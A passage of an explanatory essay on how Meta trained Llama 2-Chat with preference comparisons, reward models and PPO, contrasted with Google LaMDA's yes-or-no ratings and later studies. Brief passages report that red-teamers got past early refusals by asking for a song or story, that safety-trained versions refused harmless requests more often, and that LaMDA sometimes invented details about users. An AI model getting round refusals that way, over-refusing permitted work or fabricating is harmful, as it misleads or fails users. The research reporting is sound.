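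Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, with 45% of them in the last three. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, as Meta took on more annotators and they got faster. Most of the comparisons were about conversations of several turns. Anthropic's public collection, one of the best known at the time, had about 166,000 comparisons. LaMDA's quality classifiers had probably learned from about 61,000 rated replies, so Meta collected roughly 23 times as many judgements.

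Meta did not publish what it paid for the comparisons. They would have cost about $1 million at 70 cents each, the rate for Google's lowest-paid contractors working to their shortest deadlines. The real cost was probably higher, because Meta's annotators also had to write the prompts.

Meta worked in weekly batches, which let it run the same cycle that Google later described for Gemini. Before each new round of training, Meta collected comparisons between replies from its latest models and used them to keep the reward models accurate. Annotators began with fairly simple prompts and moved on to harder ones. As the chatbot improved, they found it harder to choose between its replies and answered "negligibly better" or "unsure" considerably more often.

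### The reward models

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, since a single model might perform poorly where the two conflict. Each began as a copy of a chat model. The researchers replaced the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They wanted the reward models to have the same knowledge as the chatbot, because a less knowledgeable one might fail to detect invented facts and reward them. LaMDA had a similar advantage, as the same model wrote and rated the replies.

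During training, the reward model scores both replies in a comparison, and the following loss measures how badly the scores fit the annotator's choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Here r_chosen and r_rejected are the two scores, log is the natural logarithm, and m is a margin that depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen reply. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the loss.

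Suppose there is no margin and the reward model gives the chosen reply 2.4 and the rejected one 1.4. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, so the reward model in effect predicts a 73% chance that an annotator would prefer the first reply. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would give the same result, because only the gap matters. The table shows the loss for different gaps, with and without a margin of 1.

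| Score gap | Predicted preference for the chosen reply, without margin | Loss without margin | Loss with a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.13 |

With a margin of 1, a score gap of 1 produces as much loss as a tie does without a margin. The reward model must therefore separate the scores further when an annotator has called one reply significantly better. Meta tried a set of smaller margins, from 1 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better", and a set of larger ones, from 3 down to 0.

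The margins made little difference. On the helpfulness test set, the reward model picked the annotator's choice 62.5% of the time without margins, 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. For pairs in which the annotator rated one reply significantly better, accuracy rose from 79.1% without margins to 80.4% with small ones and 80.7% with large ones. Raschka's guide to RLHF, *LLM Training*, contrasts Meta's format with the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the model whose training method ChatGPT is widely thought to share. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine replies at a time, and a ranking of four yields six comparisons. Meta got only one comparison from each pair of replies, but also asked annotators how much better their choice was.

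An additional term in the safety reward model's loss, which trained the model to classify replies as safe or unsafe, had a larger effect. It raised the share of unsafe replies that the model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%, while accuracy on comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. Ratings of single replies were therefore still useful for the safety reward model, because a reply can be better than the alternative and still be unacceptable.

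The final accuracy was 63.2% for helpfulness and 64.5% for safety, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, partly because many of the pairs were nearly equal. When the annotator had called one reply significantly better, the helpfulness model chose the same reply 80.7% of the time and the safety model 94.3%. For pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", both were right about 55% of the time. GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, scored 58.6% and 58.1% on the two full test sets. It had not been trained on Meta's guidelines, but its scores still suggest that the task was hard.

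A reward model trained on comparisons must also score single replies sensibly, because reinforcement learning uses it to do that. To test this, Touvron and colleagues had three people rate each reply in a set on a seven-point scale, and found that replies with higher ratings had higher average rewards. Accuracy also improved with larger reward models and more comparisons, and showed no sign of levelling off at 1.4 million comparisons.

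### Rejection sampling fine-tuning

Meta trained five successive versions of the chatbot with RLHF, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until the fourth, it used only rejection sampling fine-tuning, which is close to the reranking Google had built into LaMDA. Suppose a user wants a birthday message for a dentist. The chatbot writes four messages, and the reward model scores them 0.31, 0.62, 0.88 and 0.45 (invented numbers). With reranking, the system would send the user the third message and leave the model unchanged. Meta's engineers instead saved the third message as a training example. After doing this for many prompts, they trained the chatbot to imitate the saved replies, as it had earlier imitated the annotators' writing.

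The potential gain from sampling several replies depends on how much better the best one is than the typical one. Touvron and colleagues generated up to 100 replies to each prompt and found that the median score stayed flat while the highest kept rising, so more samples gave better examples to learn from. They also had to readjust the temperature between rounds. A higher temperature makes replies more varied, which raises the chance of an unusually good one, but too much randomness produces nonsense. For one version trained with RLHF, the best temperature for 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3.

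Generating many replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Meta did it only with the 70-billion-parameter model. Meta trained the smaller models on the large model's best replies, so some of their improvement came from copying a more capable model. Touvron and colleagues did not measure how much.

RLHF-V3, the third version of Llama 2-Chat, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Until then, Meta had chosen each round's training replies only from those written by the previous version. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can make a model lose abilities that the examples don't cover. For later rounds, Meta added the best replies from all earlier versions, and reported that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance. Meta had noticed the decline by reading poems, and gave no figures for it or for the recovery.

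### PPO and the reward

After RLHF-V4, Meta followed rejection sampling with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each iteration of PPO, the chatbot wrote one reply to each of 512 prompts, and the reward models scored the replies. PPO compares each reply's score with an estimate of the model's usual score on that prompt. It then makes the tokens in better-than-expected replies more probable and those in worse-than-expected replies less probable. Rejection sampling fine-tuning lacks the second adjustment because it trains the model only on the highest-scoring replies.

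A reply that scored well by luck could distort the model if the algorithm learned too much from it. PPO therefore limits how much the model can learn from a single batch. With Meta's settings, once a token had become 20% more probable than when the chatbot wrote the reply, a good score did not raise its probability further. A similar limit applied to reductions. The chatbot then wrote new replies with its updated parameters, whereas in rejection sampling it wrote the whole set before learning from any of it. Meta ran 200 to 400 iterations, which produced about 100,000 to 200,000 replies. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so the full run took about 18 to 37 hours.

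The algorithm maximised a score with a deduction:

reward = R − β × KL

R comes from the reward models, and KL measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting version. To calculate KL exactly, one would take every reply the chatbot might write, find the logarithm of how many times more probable it has become, and average the results. β sets how heavily training penalizes this movement. Meta used 0.01 for its two smallest models and 0.005 for the two largest.

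Suppose the replies that the chatbot now writes are typically a million times more probable than they were at the start. A reply of 234 tokens, the average in Meta's comparisons, reaches that figure if each token becomes about 6% more probable. The logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the deduction is 0.07 for the largest model and 0.14 for the smallest. Meta had rescaled R to have an average of zero and a typical spread of one, so a deduction of this size would matter little if the reply was clearly better. The deduction would be far larger for a chatbot that drifted much further.

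Meta also needed a way to combine the two reward models. It first converted their scores to numbers between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function. Normally the helpfulness score counted. The safety score took its place if annotators had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke an unsafe reply, or if the safety score was below 0.15. With invented scores, the rule works like this:

| Prompt tagged as risky | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score that counts |
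|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| No | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Under the published rule, only one of the two scores counts at a time, although Raschka describes the combined reward as a linear combination of them. The rule is closer to LaMDA's safety threshold than to Gemini's weighted sum, since a very helpful answer can't make up for a very low safety score. Unlike LaMDA, Llama 2-Chat learns from the low score and becomes less likely to write such a reply again.

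The threshold of 0.15 limited false alarms. On Meta's safety test set, it had a precision of 0.89, meaning that 89% of the replies scoring below it were unsafe, but a recall of 0.55, meaning that it caught only 55% of the unsafe replies. As a filter on a public chatbot, it would have let nearly half of them through. In training, the tags on risky prompts partly made up for these misses, because Meta used the safety score for those prompts whatever its value.

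### Further training for safety and long conversations

Meta also used context distillation for prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies. Engineers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of the prompt, collected the safer reply, and trained the chatbot to give it without the instruction. This sometimes made a good answer vaguer, so Meta scored both the original and the new reply with the safety reward model and kept the new one only if it scored higher. Meta thus used the reward model to select training data, as Google had used LaMDA's classifiers.

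To find out whether safety training made the chatbot less helpful, Meta trained six versions on about 900,000 helpfulness examples each, plus anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. Versions trained on more safety data scored much higher on safety, while the average helpfulness score held steady. But Meta's own reward models produced both scores, and the versions with more safety data also refused harmless requests more often.

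More than 350 people, including specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and election fraud, tried to make the models produce unsafe responses. One of them reported that requests for a song or a story often got past the early models' refusals. Meta trained on conversations from these tests, and over several rounds successful attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour.

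The early RLHF models also stopped following instructions after a few turns. When a model was told at the start of a conversation to play a public figure or have a particular hobby, it always followed the instruction at the second turn, but only 10% of the time at the fourth and never at the sixth. Meta generated conversations with the instruction attached to every user message, then removed it from all but the first message and fine-tuned the model on the result. Testers then found that the model followed the instruction every time, up to the twentieth turn.

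### Results

The main test covered about 4,000 prompts. Three people compared each pair of replies without knowing which model had written which. They judged helpfulness, safety and honesty together, on a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Against the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, the largest Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, it won 53%. It also beat Google's PaLM chat model by a wide margin.

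The raters often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly chance), ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on the models compared. It was towards the lower end for the ChatGPT comparison. With this much disagreement, a lead of 3.5 percentage points is small, and the result supports little more than the claim that people liked the two chatbots about equally.

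The comparison with ChatGPT also depended on the instructions. In the main test, both models received a paragraph that Meta had written for Llama 2-Chat, asking for helpful, safe and honest answers. When the researchers gave ChatGPT no such paragraph, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36%, Meta's headline figure, to 44%. On prompts without earlier conversation, it reached nearly 49%. ChatGPT did better on help with language and Llama 2-Chat on factual questions, but on some factual questions both answers were correct and raters preferred Llama 2-Chat's style.

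Between rounds, Meta used automatic judges to compare Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. When Meta's own reward models were the judges, Llama 2-Chat's win rate passed 50% on both safety and helpfulness after RLHF-V3. These scores were likely to be biased towards Llama 2-Chat, because Meta had trained it to score well with the same reward models. Touvron and colleagues therefore also used GPT-4 as a judge, randomly swapping the order of the replies. Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller under GPT-4, but the latest version still had a win rate above 60%. Human raters gave it a lower win rate of 53%, although on different prompts.

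Raschka reads these results as showing that RLHF-V5 did better with PPO than with rejection sampling alone, so adding PPO to the simpler method seems to have helped. Raschka would have liked to see a version trained with PPO and no rejection sampling, which Meta did not report. Without that version, it is hard to say whether Meta needed both.

To test safety, three raters judged each reply to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, and a reply counted as a violation if at least two of them said so. Llama 2-Chat had a similar or lower violation rate than the other chatbots, including ChatGPT. The raters agreed much more closely on safety than on helpfulness, but they applied Meta's content standards, which Touvron and colleagues acknowledged were likely to favour Llama 2-Chat. In an automatic test, the share of the largest model's outputs that were toxic fell from 24.6% after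 pre-training to 0.01% after all the later training stages. The share of its answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 50% to 64%, compared with 78% for ChatGPT.

According to Touvron and colleagues, the helpfulness test had no prompts about coding or reasoning, although one of their published examples asks the model to show its working on a sum about jelly beans. Raters judged only the last reply in multi-turn conversations. The human tests compared Llama 2-Chat with other developers' chatbots, so Meta's results, like Google's for Gemini, don't show whether RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning plus a reranker.

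Meta has since replaced PPO and changed what it rewards. For Llama 3, it kept rejection sampling but followed it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *LLMs4All* (2025) adds that Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute and worked better. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and penalises long reasoning. Meta built its October 2026 models on Muse Spark, according to its *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026).

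## The view that yes-or-no ratings were too weak a signal

A yes-or-no rating records whether a reply is acceptable, but not how good it is. When chatbots often produced nonsense, such ratings were enough to improve them. One view is that these ratings stopped being enough once most replies were acceptable, so companies began asking people to choose between good replies instead.

Nathan Lambert, who had set up the RLHF team at the AI company Hugging Face, argued something close to this in the Latent Space podcast episode *The Origin and Future of RLHF*. He said many researchers had people score replies from 0 to 10 and tried to train reward models on the scores. This "didn't really work", so they tried comparisons, which did. Lambert was recalling the field's experience and cited no experiment. A scale from 0 to 10 is much finer than yes or no, so if Lambert is right, the problem lay with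 ratings in general, not just yes-or-no ones.

Neither Google nor Meta said it adopted RLHF because yes-or-no ratings were too weak a signal. The LaMDA researchers at Google came closest to saying so when they criticised their own ratings at some length.

### Google's criticisms of its ratings

Thoppilan and colleagues were most critical of the safety ratings. Each reply got a single score of 0 or 1 for all the safety objectives together, which they called a key limitation because they couldn't tell the objectives apart or weight them differently. A reply that recommended a dangerous dose of medicine and one that contained a mild insult would both score 0, so the classifier couldn't learn which was worse. The researchers thought that categories or a scale of whole numbers might capture such differences, though each reply would still be rated on its own.

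Google's researchers also admitted that they had not examined how raters disagreed, and had made only limited efforts to check the raters' work against that of experts. They expected some of the disagreement to follow social and cultural lines, and people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the raters. Google set the quality labels by majority vote, so a reply that all five raters found interesting got the same label as one that split them three to two in favour. This weakness came from how Google combined the votes. The company could have trained the classifier to predict the share of yeses, which would have given six possible values for each question instead of two, without extra human labour.

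The labels did not cover some of LaMDA's faults. The model might repeatedly promise to answer a question later, try to end a conversation early, or invent details about the user. Thoppilan and colleagues also worried about the many rare kinds of inappropriate replies, some of them potentially serious. Most of the people who tried to provoke LaMDA found the common problems and missed the rare ones. Comparisons would not have helped much with the rare problems, since people can only compare the replies they see.

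### Replies that all pass

Google's researchers had already found that a good reply and a better one could get identical labels. Asked how to throw a ball, a chatbot might tell the user to pick it up and then throw it. That reply would be labeled sensible and specific. A better answer would describe the grip and the swing of the arm, but it would get the same two labels. Thoppilan and colleagues responded by adding a third label, "interesting".

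Replies can tie on three labels as well. Suppose a user asks how to stop a cat waking them at five in the morning, and the chatbot writes two replies, both invented here:

- A: Buy a feeder with a timer and set it for five. She'll go and wake the feeder instead.
- B: Cats hunt at dawn, so she probably thinks you're late for work.

Both make sense, are about this cat, and would probably interest most raters. Each gets three yeses, so the classifier isn't trained to score either one higher. A rater who owned a cat and had to choose would surely pick A.

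Google could have added a fourth label, "helpful", to separate these two replies. But a better chatbot would soon write two helpful replies, one suggesting the feeder and the other a later supper, and their ratings would tie again. With comparisons, engineers don't have to keep inventing labels, because people can nearly always say which of two replies they like better.

Such ties would have been common. If two replies each independently had the finished LaMDA's 92.3% chance of being rated "sensible", both would pass 85% of the time, and their ratings would differ only 14% of the time. The true share of ties was probably lower, because the replies LaMDA chose between were worse on average than the ones it sent. But an easy question tends to get several sensible replies at once, which makes ties more likely.

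Still, LaMDA's classifier could rank replies that raters would have labelled the same, because it predicted the probability of a yes. It might give one passing reply 0.97 and another 0.80. But it ranked them only by how likely they were to pass, so it could favour a plain reply that was almost certain to make sense over a more ambitious one that was riskier but better when it succeeded.

Meta's results suggest that the smallest differences between replies mattered less than this argument implies. Its reward models did little better than chance on pairs that annotators had judged nearly equal. Touvron and colleagues wrote that accuracy on clearly different replies mattered most for improving Llama 2-Chat, and that annotators also agreed more often about those. Comparisons can record small differences that a yes-or-no label misses, but those were the hardest for Meta's reward models to learn.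 Yes-or-no ratings would have recorded many of the large differences, though not all, since two replies can both pass even when one is far better.

### Good conversation and useful answers

LaMDA's quality labels measured whether a reply was good conversation. Google tested for helpfulness only when LaMDA played Mount Everest or a music recommender. The researchers prompted LaMDA with a single greeting for the Everest role and a few turns of sample conversation for the recommender role. They gave the pre-trained model the same prompts, and crowd workers then chatted with both models in both roles, for 600 turns in total.

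Three other workers labelled each reply. They counted a reply as helpful if they found it useful and its information was correct, which they checked with a search system. LaMDA's replies were helpful 65% of the time as Mount Everest and 57% as the recommender, compared with 18% and 31% for the pre-trained model. When a user asked the pre-trained Everest how tall it was, it replied that it was the highest peak on Earth and that the user was probably unworthy of the figure. LaMDA stayed in character in about 90% of messages and the pre-trained model in about 85%.

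So Google made LaMDA much more helpful without training it on any label for helpfulness. Some of the gain probably came from teaching it to look things up, since a reply with wrong facts could not count as helpful. But about 30% of Everest's replies still included facts that workers could not trace to a known source. The music recommender failed to recommend any music in about 9% of replies and gave a broken link in about 7%.

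This was a good reason to start asking people about helpfulness, as both companies did in 2023, but a weaker reason to stop asking for yes-or-no ratings. Google's workers had given yes-or-no judgements of helpfulness in this test, and Google could have collected more of them and trained a classifier to predict them, as it had for "interesting". Meta changed the question and the format together, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the format.

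### Meta's case for comparisons

Touvron and colleagues at Meta explained their change of mind by observing that even proficient annotators write unevenly, and that a chatbot imitating their replies learns from the poor ones too. It also cannot be expected to write better than the best annotator. The researchers thought people were probably more consistent when choosing between two replies than when writing them, so a reward model could quickly learn to give bad replies low scores. Their plot of the scores of successive versions of Llama 2-Chat showed the worst replies gradually disappearing.

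They added that people can judge writing they could not have produced, just as someone who can't paint can still criticise a painting. A chatbot may write a reply that no annotator would have thought of, but annotators can still recognise that it is better than the alternative. Touvron and colleagues suggested that this was the main reason language models had overtaken human annotators at some writing tasks.

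Meta's researchers also found reinforcement learning effective for its cost and the time it took, though they gave no figures. On the Latent Space podcast, Lambert guessed that Meta had spent $6 million to $8 million or more on its comparisons. Lambert's earlier estimate had turned out about four times too high. Even at that price, the method may have been cheap for what it achieved, because annotators would have needed far longer to write more than a million good replies than to choose between pairs of them.

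Nearly all of this is an argument against written examples, not against ratings, as is Google's argument for using comparisons in Gemini. LaMDA's raters didn't have to write anything either, and they too could recognise a reply better than one they could have written. Touvron and colleagues compared choosing between replies with writing them, and did not claim that choosing is more consistent than rating.

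Touvron and colleagues said they had annotators compare two replies mainly to collect a wide variety of prompts. Presumably they meant that an annotator who ranks many replies to one prompt has less time for other prompts. But by that reasoning, yes-or-no ratings should allow even more variety, since an annotator could read just one reply per prompt. Touvron and colleagues said that other ways of collecting judgements were worth considering and left them for future work.

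When Meta checked its reward models, the scores they had learned to give from comparisons rose with people's ratings of single replies on a seven-point scale. This suggests that comparisons and ratings measure much the same thing. The scores could not have tracked ratings that were mostly noise. But the check used averages, so it doesn't show that ratings could have separated two similar replies to the same prompt.

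### Studies of ratings and comparisons

Meta had tested the two formats against each other before it built BlenderBot 3. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, January 2022) compared five ways of using crowd workers to evaluate chatbots. The researchers compared the 2.7-billion-parameter version of the first BlenderBot with three weaker versions: one with no minimum reply length, one with only 90 million parameters, and one without fine-tuning on conversations. They measured how clearly each method favoured the model they expected to win.

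In one method, workers saw a reply from each model at every turn and chose the one they preferred. In another, they talked to a single model, marked each reply yes or no, and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. Workers also read pairs of finished conversations and chose between the two speakers. The table gives the expected winner's win rate on the question about overall preference, where 50% means no measured difference. For the ratings, the researchers drew repeated samples and counted how often the expected winner scored higher.

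| Weakness of the other model | Comparison, each turn | Yes-or-no rating, each turn | Comparison, whole conversation | 1-to-5 rating, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74% | 55% | 77% | 58% |
| Fewer parameters | 49% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| No fine-tuning | 93% | 64% | 70% | 71% |

Yes-or-no ratings barely detected the difference in length, and they were much less sensitive than turn-by-turn comparisons to the lack of fine-tuning. For model size, the ratings were slightly more sensitive, and the turn-by-turn comparisons detected no difference. Smith and colleagues concluded that no method was best overall. They suspected that seeing replies side by side made the difference in length more obvious. If so, the comparisons' extra sensitivity may partly have been sensitivity to length, and a reward model trained on such choices could learn to favour long replies whether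 or not they were better.

A more serious problem in the same study was that scores depended heavily on the day the researchers collected them, probably because different workers took part. The researchers had to test all four models at the same time to get fair results. A company that gathers ratings for months could end up training its classifier on several different standards. Comparisons largely remove the effect of differences in strictness between raters, which is why Meta's researchers had already preferred them for evaluating the first BlenderBot.

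Meta's researchers therefore had good evidence in favor of comparisons seven months before they released BlenderBot 3. Jason Weston worked on both projects. Yet the BlenderBot 3 demo asked the public to rate single replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. That was a natural choice for a website that showed one reply at a time, but it suggests that Meta still thought ratings were worth collecting.

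Smith and colleagues evaluated finished chatbots. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, also studied the effects of training on each kind of judgement. They used Alpaca, a small 7-billion-parameter chat model, to write five replies to each of about 5,200 instructions. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, separately, comparisons between pairs of replies, with ties allowed.

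The ratings were bunched near the top, with about 80% above 4 and a large share at the full 7. Even a seven-point scale can therefore leave too little room to separate good replies, and it did so with a fairly weak chatbot. When Bansal and colleagues used the ratings to infer which of two replies was better, the result differed from the human comparison in 58% of 500 cases. Random answers would have disagreed about 67% of the time if all three outcomes (a win for either reply or a tie) were equally common. The disagreements tended to involve replies of similar quality, and many probably arose because one method gave a tie and the other didn't. People also tended to give higher ratings to replies packed with information, but to favour accuracy when they saw two replies together.

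Human judgements were too few for training, so Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons. They used each to choose the best of several replies from Alpaca. When people compared the results, the reward model trained on comparisons improved Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the results, the gains were 4 points with the comparison model and 5 with the ratings model. Each format looked better when the test used the same format, although the lead for ratings was tiny. Google and Meta both relied on side-by-side tests in 2023, which may have made comparisons look like better training data than they were.

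The most closely matched comparison of the two formats comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a paper from Nvidia (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Three to five annotators looked at each prompt with two replies. They first rated each reply on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which reply was better and by how much. They could call a tie only if both replies were hopeless. About 7,100 pairs remained after the researchers removed those on which annotators disagreed too much or showed no clear overall preference.

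Ratings and comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference. But when two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This is good evidence for the argument about ties. The rating scale had five steps, and a yes-or-no scale would have produced many more ties.

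Losing that detail mattered less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must give the better of two replies a higher score.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength of preference | 91.5 |
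| Comparisons, with a margin like Meta's | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strong preferences counting for more | 92.7 |
| Ratings of helpfulness, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

A further adjustment raised the combined model to 94.1. A model trained only on ratings did as well as the best one trained only on comparisons, even though RewardBench consists entirely of comparisons. Training on comparisons that recorded only the winner worked less well than training on ratings. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format mattered little as long as the training used all the information annotators gave. If that is right, LaMDA's labels were weak because they had only two values, and Google could have fixed them by using a longer scale.

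Annotators in the Nvidia study saw both replies when they rated each one, so they could adjust the ratings to reflect which they liked better, whereas LaMDA's raters judged one reply at a time. Neither the Nvidia researchers nor Bansal and colleagues trained a model on yes-or-no labels, so both studies tested a stronger form of rating than the one Google had used.

Ratings are also more practical for filtering. The Nvidia model trained on ratings gave scores between about 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful, so engineers could discard everything below 2. The best combined model, which finished its training on comparisons, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and these were meaningful only relative to the scores of other replies to the same prompt. Ratings were the right kind of data for LaMDA's safety filter because it needed a fixed threshold.

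More recent work treats ratings and comparisons as complementary. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), one assumption behind the popularity of comparisons is that people find comparing easier than scoring. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) studied how to use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and comparisons to find the best items in a large pool on a limited budget. A few ratings quickly show which items are roughly good. Comparisons are wasteful at that stage, because 16 items make 120 pairs, many of which pit one bad item against another. Once the good items are known, comparisons rank them far more efficiently than ratings do. Goldberger and Rudi tested their method in simulations, but they also cite experimental evidence from *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) that combining the two formats can give better estimates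 of quality.

If the same holds for chatbots, yes-or-no ratings suited the systems of 2020 to 2022, which still gave many bad replies, and comparisons became more useful as the replies improved. This is probably the best argument for the view. But comparisons also become less informative as a chatbot improves. For example, Meta's annotators had more and more trouble choosing between Llama 2-Chat's replies.

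Written criteria can also make human judgements more informative. *RewardAnything* (2025) criticises the usual methods of training reward models for leaving the purpose of the judgements unclear, and proposes a reward model that scores replies against principles written in ordinary language. LaMDA's raters had worked from written safety objectives, but the single label didn't show which objective a reply had broken. Explanations don't always help. Wang and colleagues also trained models to write out the annotators' reasons before choosing a reply, and these scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a similar model that only named the better reply.

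### Google's plan for more ratings

In January 2022, Thoppilan and colleagues on the LaMDA team still expected further gains from ratings. They had already made large gains with a modest amount of data and saw no sign that these were about to stop. They planned to collect significantly more labels for the same classifiers, expand and revise the safety objectives, and recruit and train raters more carefully. They also suggested setting different filter thresholds for different applications, since some need more caution than others.

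One team at Google held this view before ChatGPT, and others there may have disagreed. Both companies still used ratings after they moved to RLHF, Google in Gemini's reward models and Meta in its safety reward model.

Even a company convinced that comparisons were better could use them without reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues used their comparison-trained reward model only to rerank Alpaca's responses and left the model's parameters unchanged. Google could have done the same with LaMDA by replacing the ranking formula with a reward model and continuing to show users the best of 16 candidates.

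## The view that filtering could not improve the model itself

Choosing the best of 16 candidate replies works only if at least one is good. Meta's researchers named this as a weakness of reranking in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* in August 2022. They added that reranking does not improve the candidates, because it only scores replies the chatbot has already written. If all 16 are bad, the user gets a bad reply or a stock sentence. RLHF should make the chatbot write good replies more often.

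### The odds of one good candidate

Suppose a fraction p of the replies a chatbot might write to a prompt are good. If it writes n candidates independently, the chance that all of them are bad is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is good is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 16 candidates, that chance is 56% if 5% of replies are good, but 8% if only 0.5% are.

| Share of replies that are good | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
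|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 8% | 27% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| 30% | 30% | 76% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

Reranking therefore helps most with prompts that the chatbot sometimes answers well already. A prompt in the top row would need about 164 candidates to reach the 56% chance that 16 candidates give in the row below. These figures assume that the classifier always recognises a good reply, which no real classifier does.

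Reinforcement learning, like reranking, needs some good replies to work with, since it can only reward what the chatbot writes. But it can use rare good replies to improve later ones. If 0.5% of replies are good, a training run of 100,000 replies will include about 500 good ones, and what the chatbot learns from them may carry over to other prompts. A reranker needs a good reply among the candidates each time someone asks a question.

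### The cost of unused replies

Generating N candidates generally costs N times as much as generating one, as Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) of Google DeepMind note in *BOND*. The system can generate the candidates in parallel, so the user needn't wait N times as long, but the company still pays for the computing. With RLHF, it pays most of the extra cost once, during training.

A rough calculation shows how quickly training could save as much computation as it uses. Meta's PPO run for Llama 2-Chat produced at most about 200,000 replies. A chatbot that ranks 16 candidates discards 15 for every answer, so it would discard 200,000 in about 13,000 answers. Training takes more computation per reply because it also updates the model, but even at ten times as much, the savings would match it after about 130,000 answers. Users of the BlenderBot 3 demo gave feedback on twice that many messages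 in its first few days. The calculation leaves out the engineers' time and Meta's earlier rounds of training, but a popular chatbot would soon make up for those as well.

Reranking doesn't always require much extra computation. Some chatbots use beam search, which already produces several candidate replies, so reranking only adds a small classifier to score them. When Arora, Shuster and colleagues timed such a system at Meta for *DIRECTOR* (2022), reranking raised the time per reply from 0.228 to 0.247 seconds. Reranking is also easier to revise. If a company changes its mind about what makes a good reply, it only has to update the reward model, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out, whereas RLHF requires training the chatbot again.

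### Training LaMDA on selected dialogue

The objection that filtering leaves the generator unchanged applies to reranking, but Google also used LaMDA's classifiers to select dialogue for fine-tuning, which did change the generator. Meta's researchers tested a form of rejection sampling fine-tuning, which they called reward-based learning, and described it as similar to Google's approach.

Meta's chatbot learned from its own best replies, while LaMDA learned from existing conversations. A chatbot that learns from its own best replies can write better ones and then learn from those. Google could have done this with LaMDA's classifiers, without collecting comparisons or using a reinforcement learning algorithm.

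### Meta's test of yes-or-no feedback

Meta's researchers asked crowd workers what they would like a chatbot to help with and collected 1,108 tasks, such as finding small hypoallergenic dogs or choosing gravel for a driveway. Workers then tried to complete these tasks with a chatbot, marked each reply as satisfactory or not, and explained what was wrong with the bad ones. The full collection has more than 210,000 utterances from over 14,000 conversations. The first round of training, which produced the results below, used about 38,500 rated replies.

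The researchers trained a classifier with 311 million parameters on the yes-or-no labels and used it for both reranking and reward-based learning. They also tried DIRECTOR, the method that Meta favoured for BlenderBot 3. DIRECTOR gives the language model a second output layer, which estimates, for every possible next token, whether it would lead towards a satisfactory reply. The system multiplies the two outputs to choose each token:

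P(token) ∝ P_language model(token) × P_classifier(good | token)^γ

The setting γ controls how much influence the classifier has. Suppose a chatbot is explaining how to descale a kettle and has written "Fill it with water and a little". With invented numbers and γ = 1, the next word might be chosen like this:

| Next word | Language model | Classifier | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
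| bleach | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 11% |
| vinegar | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 78% |
| sand | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 11% |

A reranker could reject the reply about bleach only after it was complete, and would then need another candidate that happened to mention vinegar. DIRECTOR can steer away from the bad word before writing it, so it doesn't depend on having such a candidate.

Crowd workers then talked to the improved versions of two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. The table shows the percentage of replies the workers marked as good.

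| Method | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 49.3% |
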